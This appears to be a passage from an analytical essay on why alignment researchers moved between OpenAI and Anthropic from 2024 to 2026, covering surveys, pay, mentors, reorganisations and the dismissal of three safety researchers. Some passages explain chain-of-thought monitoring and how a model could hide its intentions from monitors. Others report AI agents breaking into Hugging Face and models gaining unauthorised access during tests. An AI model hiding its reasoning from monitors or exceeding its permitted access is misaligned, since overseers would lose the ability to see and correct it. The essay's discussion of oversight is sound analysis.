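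A MATS survey from early to mid-2024 provides a rough baseline. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The published results do not break these figures down by employer. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic in June. That team studies "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a dangerous flaw so that researchers can examine it. The respondent wanted to do alignment work that could inform safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, get experience at a frontier lab, and build up savings. They did not mention OpenAI. Given how long hiring usually takes, they had probably applied before Leike resigned.

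MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Participation was voluntary, and MATS warns that the answers lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The results also put all the frontier labs in one category, so they would not show a move from OpenAI to Anthropic. The combined category looks wrong too. Depending on the cohort, 50% to 100% of respondents count as being at a frontier lab and 83% to 100% as being at an AI safety organisation, so the two groups must overlap a great deal. Some cohorts have as few as four respondents, and the shares rise and fall from one cohort to the next with no clear change around May 2024, so I would not read anything into them either way.

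A third count, in the advertisement for the programme's ninth round, doesn't help either, because it combines Anthropic with other employers. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at employers including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and a British government institute.

### Mentors who hire their trainees

The MATS surveys are more informative about how people get jobs. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with better technical or research skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. A mentor who has worked with someone for about three months knows far more about them than an interviewer does, and can recommend them to colleagues or hire them.

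This gives an advantage to whichever lab supplies mentors. MATS describes how Hubinger mentored Nina Panickssery in the summer of 2023. She published an award-winning paper on steering language models from that work, joined Anthropic as a research scientist, and then mentored later trainees. Each trainee who joins a lab can therefore bring in others, and this cycle had already begun at Anthropic before the 2024 departures from OpenAI.

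Other labs benefit too. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, named Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Arthur Conmy of DeepMind among the programme's mentors. But the departures probably shifted this competition in Anthropic's favour, because OpenAI loses a possible mentor when an experienced alignment researcher leaves, and Anthropic gains one if that researcher joins it.

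Leike's move is the clearest example. Without the events of 2024, some of the people who followed him to Anthropic would presumably have worked for him at OpenAI. A survey of people's reasons for joining Anthropic would probably miss this effect.

### Growth, pay and a donation match

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy for researchers, flexible working, a career path that did not require becoming a manager, and Claude's popularity among developers. It did not mention the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team. It offered no survey to support these explanations, and most large technology companies would say similar things about themselves. Dario Amodei has argued that staff turned down Meta's offers because they believed in Anthropic's mission, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

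The simplest alternative explanation is that Anthropic had jobs to offer. A lab that more than doubles its technical staff every year will hire many alignment researchers even if few of them prefer it. A researcher who applied to three labs and got one offer did not choose between them.

Money is a more complicated explanation. A commenter on Carlsmith's post about moving to Anthropic wrote that the company was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. Anthropic's stock also became far more valuable. Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that when the company went public in November 2026, many of its employees were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires. An alignment researcher deciding where to work in 2025 might well have hoped for such a gain but could not have counted on it.

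Pay did not clearly favour Anthropic over OpenAI, though. Nolan wrote that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and that the company had reportedly offered retention bonuses of over $2 million to stop people leaving for Sutskever's start-up. By early 2026 OpenAI was offering more stock-based pay than its competitors, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. If pay were the main factor, OpenAI should have done better at hiring and keeping researchers than it did.

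Anthropic did have one financial benefit that especially suited effective altruists. An employee explained in the same discussion that the company matched donations of equity. It gave three dollars for every dollar donated by relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for every dollar donated by later staff, on up to a quarter. With $1 million in equity, an early employee could donate $500,000 and have $2 million go to charity, while a later one could donate $250,000 and have $500,000 go to charity. Many alignment researchers come from a movement that encourages people to give away much of their income, so the early match, which had nothing to do with OpenAI, may have been worth more to them than a higher salary elsewhere.

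### Carlsmith's move in November 2025

Carlsmith, who was not part of the 2024 dispute, left a funder for Anthropic to work on Claude's written principles. At the funder he had led a team that examined the case for worrying about AI. He moved mainly because he thought this "might be the best way" he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He thought his background in philosophy suited the job. After years of writing about frontier labs from a distance, he also wanted to see how one worked and to be near the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice.

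These reasons all attracted Carlsmith to Anthropic, but OpenAI may have influenced one part of his reasoning. He wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. He did not name those competitors or mention the departures. A candidate with a view like that can rule out an employer before comparing specific jobs. If OpenAI had offered him the same work, its reputation might have been decisive, but he does not say that he received such an offer.

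Nor was he endorsing Anthropic without reservation:

- He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in that.
- He believed that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.
- He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he would have liked.
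- He doubted how much his own job would matter. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their written principles, and better principles won't help with those.

He also worried that Anthropic was already taking too much of the AI safety community's talent. Concentrating so many people in one company could make them think alike, discourage them from criticising it, and leave the whole field exposed if the company went wrong. He joined anyway, and described himself as "mostly just biting the bullet" on this point. He also saw an advantage in the concentration, because it meant more colleagues who shared his concerns. This is another way an early lead in hiring can sustain itself, whatever caused it.

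Before accepting, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He accepted equity, at least for the time being, partly for what he could donate and partly for his and his family's security. One reader objected that someone who helps decide how Claude should behave should not stand to lose a fortune if they conclude that it is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and said he might give up the equity later.

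His decision is unusually well documented, but it is only one case. He was an established writer with a job designed around his skills, and he decided 18 months after Leike resigned. A newly trained researcher in June 2024 may have reasoned differently.

### Weighing the causes

The departures probably explain much of the movement of senior alignment researchers from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Leike's move is the strongest evidence for this, though Schulman's stated reasons are evidence against it, and the group is small. The departures probably explain little of the movement of engineers. Anthropic was growing faster than its rivals and had been founded by people who left OpenAI, and DeepMind lost engineers to Anthropic at a similar ratio without a comparable crisis.

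The effect on new alignment researchers is the hardest to judge, and it matters most to anyone choosing a first job. My guess is that the departures had a moderate effect on this group, mostly by moving mentors and research leaders to Anthropic and less through anger about the compute pledge or the exit agreements. Anthropic already had strong alignment teams and its own supply of trainees, so it would probably have gained on OpenAI anyway, but more slowly. The MATS figures are also consistent with an effect twice as large or close to zero.

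### What would separate push from pull

The best evidence would be the decisions of people who had offers from two labs. Suppose that before May 2024, 60% of alignment researchers with offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI chose Anthropic, as did 55% of those choosing between Anthropic and DeepMind. A year later the shares are 85% and 65%. Anthropic has gained 10 points against DeepMind, which suggests that it has become more attractive in general. It has gained 25 points against OpenAI. The additional 15 points would be a reasonable estimate of how much OpenAI had put people off. (These numbers are invented.)

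The estimate would count Leike's effect as general appeal, because his arrival made Anthropic more attractive than either rival, even though he came because of the trouble at OpenAI. DeepMind also tightened its publication rules, which could make Anthropic's general appeal look greater than it was. The sample would also miss the people OpenAI put off most, because they would never have applied there. Counting applications as well as offers would help with that.

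Data on where else people went would also help. A researcher who only wants to avoid OpenAI can go to DeepMind, a university, a government institute or a safety nonprofit. If the departures pushed many researchers away from OpenAI, all of these should have gained people at its expense after May 2024, roughly in proportion to the jobs they had. If nearly all the gain went to Anthropic, something about Anthropic was drawing people in. MATS could partly answer this by asking alumni which employers made them offers and when.

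## Who joined and who left OpenAI's safety work, January 2025 to July 2026

At least three experienced safety researchers joined OpenAI in roughly the year after June 2025, which suggests that the events of 2024 had not made the company unacceptable to alignment researchers. They joined even though its reputation had not recovered. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long compilation of complaints about OpenAI's leaders, governance and safety culture. The press had already reported much of it, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, but candidates could now find it all in one place.

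### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had been studying AI companies' models from outside the companies. In July 2025 Korbak and Wang worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming. That month Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

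Korbak, Wang and Balesni later described their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. MATS's short profile, *Tomek Korbak*, has more detail about Korbak's earlier jobs.

| Person | Earlier work | Joined OpenAI | Work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Training models to be honest at Anthropic, then UK AISI | After July 2025 | Monitoring models' reasoning; co-writing OpenAI's safety strategy |
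| Wang | OpenAI policy intern in 2019, then led a team at UK AISI | Second half of 2025 | Co-leading work on safety cases |
| Balesni | Founding member of Apollo Research | After July 2025 | Testing alignment, studying how misalignment arises, monitoring |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

Korbak, who joined to work on chain-of-thought monitorability, is the only one of the three with a clear reason on record. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A second AI system can read that text and flag signs of a plan to cheat or do damage. This catches some misbehaviour because models often write such plans out explicitly, using phrases like "Let's hack" before they exploit a flaw in a task.

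In the paper, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect the text to be informative. The first is that nearly all frontier models are transformers, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before they produce the next piece of text. On a hard enough problem, they have to write down intermediate results and read them back. The second is that current models tend to write down their reasoning even on easier problems that don't require it. This reason is much weaker, because a model that detects monitoring might stop writing its reasoning down.

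The method is also fragile, and developers control much of what could break it. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift from readable English. A developer that rewards innocent-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak said the most worrying possibility was that the field would move to designs that do more of their reasoning without words.

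Outsiders can test a finished model, but the lab makes the choices that preserve or ruin monitoring during training. Leike made a similar argument for working inside OpenAI in 2023, and the company now uses it to recruit. In an advertisement for a monitoring researcher, OpenAI tells applicants that its monitors already look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Staff use what the monitors find to fix the training set-up, without training the model directly against a monitor.

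DeepMind and Anthropic could have made much the same offer, but all three went to OpenAI. Eleven of the paper's authors worked at DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, where Korbak had already worked. The three knew one another and may have influenced each other's decisions, so their choices are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and we don't know what other offers they had. One particular attraction of OpenAI was Bowen Baker, a senior author of the paper, whose experiments had suggested that using a monitor's verdicts as a training reward makes the reasoning less informative. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who run OpenAI's research, were also co-authors, so a recruit could expect the people in charge of training to know why the subject mattered.

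OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026 over what it called a breach of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In their letter afterwards, Korbak and colleagues still spoke well of the job, writing that they had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on independent experts. The letter is better evidence about working there in 2025 than anything on a recruiting page, because people who have just lost their jobs rarely flatter their employer without reason. They did have a motive to praise the old culture, though, since they were accusing the company of damaging it.

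They also seem to have had real work to do. Korbak helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models, a problem he and Balesni had warned about in 2025. Wang coined the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition that popularised the term, so concern about AI risk at the company had clearly outlasted the Superalignment team.

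### Other recruits and a new supply of mentors

OpenAI's safety staff also began offering a group of projects through the training programme MATS. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* tentatively lists 18 mentors. Ollie Matthews came from UK AISI's control team, which works on keeping models from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Sam Arnesen came from a New York University group that studies scalable oversight. Gabriel Wu had directed a student AI safety group at Harvard, and Micah Carroll was on leave from a doctorate on alignment at Berkeley.

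Including Korbak, five of the 18 had clearly worked in AI safety before OpenAI. Most of the others had come from general machine-learning doctorates or technology companies such as Google. Leike had wanted that kind of mixture in 2023. The profiles don't include joining dates, so some of the 18 may have been at OpenAI since before the 2024 departures.

Mentors like these had helped Anthropic recruit newcomers, and OpenAI could now offer supervision on a similar range of subjects, including scalable oversight, monitoring, interpretability and stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. Some projects use data from OpenAI's deployed products, which a university or nonprofit could not easily match. Counting the MATS fellows who chose these projects, and those OpenAI later hired, would be a good test of whether its reputation among newcomers had recovered.

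### A head of preparedness from Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether new models could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The official responsible for catastrophic risk stepped down in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as head of preparedness, according to Provenance Brief's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* (2026).

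Provenance Brief summarises other outlets' stories, so it is a weak source for the Anthropic connection. The appointment is better supported. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* confirms that OpenAI hired a head of preparedness early in 2026 and quotes Altman's description of the job, but does not mention Anthropic.

If the report is right, OpenAI could still persuade a safety specialist to leave the employer most of OpenAI's critics preferred. It had more to offer in this case than in most, because the company has only one such job and few like it exist anywhere. Scandinaro's reasons are not on record, and a senior title can attract someone who would not have taken an ordinary research post there.

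### What OpenAI offered outside researchers

OpenAI also started an *Alignment Research Blog* for informal updates, where staff have described more efficient ways to find the data needed for safety tests. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the blog, Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The blog helps candidates see who works on what and helps OpenAI pass Barnes's publication test for the 80,000 Hours job board.

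OpenAI took a more substantial step when it released its monitorability tests. It published datasets and code so that outsiders could build on the tests and rival labs could report comparable results. It also added test results to the system cards, or published safety reports, of several existing models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. Outsiders cannot repeat all of the tests because some depend on private or restricted data.

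*Chain of Thought Monitorability* had recommended in 2025 that developers create such tests, publish the scores and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. OpenAI has done the first two. The third would be much harder, because a bad score might mean going back to an earlier version of a model or abandoning a more efficient design. OpenAI does use monitors to catch misbehaviour during training, but that is different from changing a training run because the monitors have become less reliable.

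OpenAI also worked with outside testers. In 2025 it and Anthropic tested each other's models. That September, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described its collaboration with the American and British government institutes and presented the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements of this kind. Such work lets institute staff see how a company behaves before they decide whether to join it. Korbak, Wang and Matthews all came to OpenAI from UK AISI. But institute staff may be less willing to criticise a company where they hope to work.

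OpenAI also gave grants for outside research and launched a Safety Fellowship in April 2026. Like the Superalignment Fast Grants in 2023, these programmes help people who want to do alignment work without joining OpenAI. They are weak evidence about conditions inside the company, since OpenAI was running the Fast Grants during the same months in which its own alignment team reportedly could not get enough compute.

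The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the whole company. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment team until the period of the Anthropic split, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Altman and three other directors led the committee when OpenAI created it in 2024. Christiano's appointment partly makes up for his earlier departure, because it gives alignment researchers someone on the board who understands their work in detail. As a director, he also does not depend on OpenAI's research managers for his budget, a dependence that weakened Leike's position.

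OpenAI did not publish how much compute its alignment teams received, the one number that would have addressed Leike's main complaint. A researcher weighing an offer in 2026 could read the company's alignment papers and run some of its tests, but couldn't look up that number.

### Vallone and other staff who left

Andrea Vallone's move in January 2026 was OpenAI's clearest new loss to Anthropic. In three years at OpenAI, she set up the Model Policy research group and worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them or show signs of a mental-health crisis. At Anthropic, she reports to Leike.

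It is unclear whether her move was a late effect of the 2024 departures. Leike's presence may well have helped, but neither that report nor others at the time gave her reasons. Her work also differed from the Superalignment team's. She worked on how existing versions of ChatGPT should treat vulnerable people, while families were suing over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Someone in that job could want to leave because of the strain, or because of a disagreement unrelated to superintelligence or compute.

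It is unclear how many others left OpenAI for Anthropic. In July, Chang (2026) wrote in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic. They could include people who left in 2024, such as Leike and Schulman, and people who never worked on alignment.

Some other departures that the press linked to safety had different reasons. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do at OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, complaining of a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) covers both men alongside Vallone and reports that OpenAI refused or reduced funding for projects that were not about language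 models. If so, managers turned down requests from other staff as well as from alignment researchers. That makes hostility to safety a less likely explanation for the 2024 shortage, and a general preference for the main product a more likely one.

Two disputes became public in February 2026. According to KFGO, a researcher resigned over the plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT because she thought they could be used to manipulate users. The other dispute concerned the safety executive OpenAI had dismissed in January, who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". A candidate could reasonably see her case as a warning about what happens to people who object, but the two accounts conflict, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

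### The end of the Mission Alignment team

In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed the group and moved its seven employees to other teams. Joshua Achiam, its leader, became chief futurist. (Platformer's author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and the team took over some projects from Brundage's AGI Readiness team. It was much smaller than the Superalignment team and had no comparable programme for controlling superhuman AI, though Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* called it that team's apparent successor. Because of the name, people easily mistook its closure for a second closure of the Superalignment team. OpenAI's technical alignment work continued elsewhere in the company,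 under Mia Glaese as head of alignment by the time of the July reorganisation.

OpenAI gave up a group with a standing duty to think about the mission as a whole. The seven people kept their jobs, but their projects may not survive the transfer. This was the second time in 16 months that the company had broken up such a team. Achiam's new role lasted about five months, and in July he told colleagues that he was leaving after nine years.

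### Safety moves under research

Johannes Heidecke left in the same week as Achiam. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, after Weng left. His work covered model alignment, systems that reward a model for following written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. He had stayed through the 2024 departures and been promoted during them, so his own exit is harder to dismiss as a result of that year's grievances.

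In a memo that Zeff described in WIRED, Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, took Heidecke's post on an interim basis and reported to Glaese, whose role added a layer of management above the existing teams.

Chen attributed the change to faster model training and more frequent releases, which he said made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff involved earlier in decisions about models and launches. Glaese's background makes this more convincing, because she was already head of alignment and the change put the company's senior alignment manager in charge of its wider safety work. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had broken up its best-known alignment group.

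The objection is that one executive is now responsible for both research progress and the checks that might delay it. If a test finds a problem the week before a launch, that executive must decide how serious it is while having other reasons to want the launch to go ahead. Chen's account of shorter release cycles suggests that this situation had become more common. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 a few days earlier and said it showed some worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with previous models.

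None of this shows that OpenAI cut its safety checks. Gizmodo mocked the turnover but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of such cuts, and that a young industry may need to keep moving its safety staff around. Heidecke did not publicly blame the merger, at least in the reports that revealed it. Stan pointed out that the company had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in under two years. When reorganisations are this frequent, a new recruit can't be confident that the manager making promises at the interview will still be there a year later.

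The Preparedness team changed next. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it and given its subjects to senior staff in other teams, which OpenAI denied. A spokesperson said in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI seem to agree that separate specialists now handled separate risks, but disagree about whether they were still a team. The statement left Scandinaro's position unclear. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that OpenAI had described staff cuts as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, after Altman told employees to drop side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT.

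### Which researchers OpenAI could still recruit

The record fits a split better than a general recovery or a continued decline. OpenAI attracted technical researchers who wanted to monitor and control its newest models, but it had much more trouble keeping senior people who ran safety organisations or worked on the company's wider obligations. Scandinaro is an exception to the second pattern, and Wang's work on safety cases falls between the two groups.

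This is a change from 2024, when most of the known losses were technical researchers like Leike, Burns and Wu. Reported moves of safety staff between OpenAI and Anthropic had also become less one-sided. Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic, while Scandinaro apparently moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Two moves are far too few to set against SignalFire's ratio of eight to one, but they show that OpenAI could still hire from Anthropic despite its reputation.

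Some of the split may come from how arrivals and departures are recorded. Reporters cover the resignation of a head of safety but seldom that of an ordinary researcher, while staff profiles and mentor lists show people who have joined and drop those who have left. Relying on these sources would make almost any company appear to be gaining researchers and losing leaders. Fast growth may also explain some of OpenAI's hires, as it does some of Anthropic's.

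The hires are strong evidence that OpenAI could still recruit capable people for alignment work, but they give little indication of how often it got its first choice. It probably competed best for researchers like Korbak, whose work depended on decisions made during training and who already knew people there. Researchers who cared more about stable leadership, or wanted a say in when the company released its models, had less reason to choose OpenAI in July 2026 than a year earlier.

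## How safety researchers judged both companies by December 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on new models over safety concerns, a few days after Anthropic said it did not need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that the companies seemed to have swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

### OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not

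OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached "critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI slowed Astra's release and began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still hypothetical.

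Anthropic had set out its safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed those safeguards, because the safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had made OpenAI stop.

This contrast doesn't show which company was more careful. If both companies would pause at the same level of danger, OpenAI paused because its models behaved worse, which reflects poorly on its alignment work. If their models were equally dangerous, OpenAI was the more cautious company. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because the answer depended largely on tests each company had run on its own unreleased models.

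Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She had little reason to flatter him, which makes her praise more credible. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and argued that without a pause even more of its researchers would leave. If he is right, the pause helped OpenAI keep its staff, as Leike had said the 20% pledge did, and researchers had more influence over the company than Raemon had believed in 2024.

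Neither company stopped altogether, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also had incidents of its own, in which its models gained unauthorised access during tests that mistakenly let them reach the internet.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which put at risk any goodwill the company had earned in August. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its own AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

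OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". They responded with a four-page letter on 8 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's subsequent statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that OpenAI described a significant breach of trust, beyond what the three had disclosed, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

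Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also told TechCrunch of a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and denied that the company had retaliated against them.

Each of the three told a different story:

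- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.
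- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he had the support of OpenAI executives and board members, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

They also denied leaking a story to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that Astra's design raised concerns about how well people could monitor it.

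The two sides agree on some of the facts. Korbak accepts that he was in close contact with METR, Wang that she opened the email, and Balesni that he shared materials. They disagree about whether any of this broke a rule. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that policies for it "were being developed in real time". Both could be true if OpenAI applied a general confidentiality policy to a kind of work that nobody anticipated when writing the policy.

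### Was it retaliation?

Some of the circumstances fit Balesni's explanation. All three had posted on X in September, either to call for AI companies to slow down or to raise safety concerns. OpenAI dismissed them about a month after METR published its report on the break-in, and apparently gave Korbak nothing in writing.

However, they are unlikely to have been dismissed for their opinions alone. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, so dismissing people for that view would have meant dismissing many more. Pachocki, one of OpenAI's most senior scientists, had also said that he favoured voluntary steps to slow AI development and binding rules for all the companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. Korbak and Balesni differed from most of those colleagues in how closely they worked with people outside OpenAI. Wang's case fits that pattern less well, since the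 reason she was given concerned an executive's email.

A third possibility is that the researchers broke rules that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone who had caused it less trouble. Testing this would require knowing how the company treated other employees who made similar mistakes.

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". The company had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over an alleged leak in 2024, and a safety executive in January 2026. Each time, it gave a reason that was unrelated to safety concerns and impossible for outsiders to check. The pattern justifies some suspicion, but reporters are much more likely to cover a dismissal when the person worked on safety. Without figures for other departments, we can't tell whether safety staff were more likely to be dismissed.

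### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. The company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, how the dismissals had happened and how it protects employees who raise concerns. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review of either side's account.

There can be good reasons for such silence. Describing confidential information may reveal some of it, and a company that expects a lawsuit will say as little as possible. Privacy is a weaker reason here, because the three had already discussed their cases in public.

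Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, wanted the company to say more. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. But the Chinese technology outlet ifanr reported that he thought the type of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such a drastic and potentially damaging step was justified. Passing METR the logs of an incident it was investigating, for example, is very different from passing a rival the design of a new model. OpenAI could probably have described the type of information without revealing the information itself.

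### Why staff might be afraid to speak

The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. The communications could have had that effect even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

Suppose a researcher wants to send METR a transcript of an AI agent's reasoning. If a written rule allows this once someone has removed details of the model's design, the researcher can follow it. But if they know only that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR, the safest choice is to send nothing. A cautious person will avoid more kinds of contact when OpenAI explains less.

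The only evidence that staff are afraid comes from the three dismissed employees. By their account, anyone who could confirm it would be reluctant to do so. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements kept many former staff quiet. This had improved, as the three criticised the company at length about a week after their dismissal became public.

In their letter, they asked OpenAI to place outside safety auditors inside the company, as it had promised, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to keep an open dialogue between its researchers and the wider safety field. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

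Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already raised concern about the auditors' access in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September. The letter cited reporting and research suggesting that the company might have limited the independent audit of the break-in. It named METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, as the auditors that had received information. A contract that states what auditors may see and who may show it to them would deal with much of the problem and protect the next person who has Korbak's job.

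Neither Chan nor Bot Mutiny named a new employer for any of the three. Their next jobs would help explain why they left. A return to Anthropic would suggest that Korbak objected mainly to OpenAI, while a return to government could mean that he no longer wanted to work for any AI company.

### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the dismissals, David Robinson announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI because its "culture is broken". TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, which made him one of its longest-serving employees. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

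OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A hypothetical calculation shows why he might want this. If each launch had a 10% chance of a serious unforeseen failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches would be about 72%. A company can live with that while the failures are small, and learn from each one, but learning afterwards is little help once a single failure can do irreversible damage.

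The usual defence of iterative deployment is that real use exposes problems no test would find. A company that holds its models back may first meet those problems in a later, more dangerous model. Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands large language models, so it is not obvious what the equivalent of nuclear rigour would be. OpenAI replied only that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

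Some readers thought Robinson's essay was the best of its kind because it treated safety as a practical subject with an established literature. Others said that anyone who resigns from an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much of its stock they own and have sold. That information would be useful, but it would not affect the strength of his argument about repeated launches.

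Robinson thought AI companies in general were not "nearly careful enough", and used OpenAI as the case he knew. He was not comparing employers, which is the most important detail for a candidate. A week later, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), an NPR interview, described him as the latest of several tech employees to quit over AI safety. There seems to be no public record of where he went next.

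### The argument that Anthropic sped up the race

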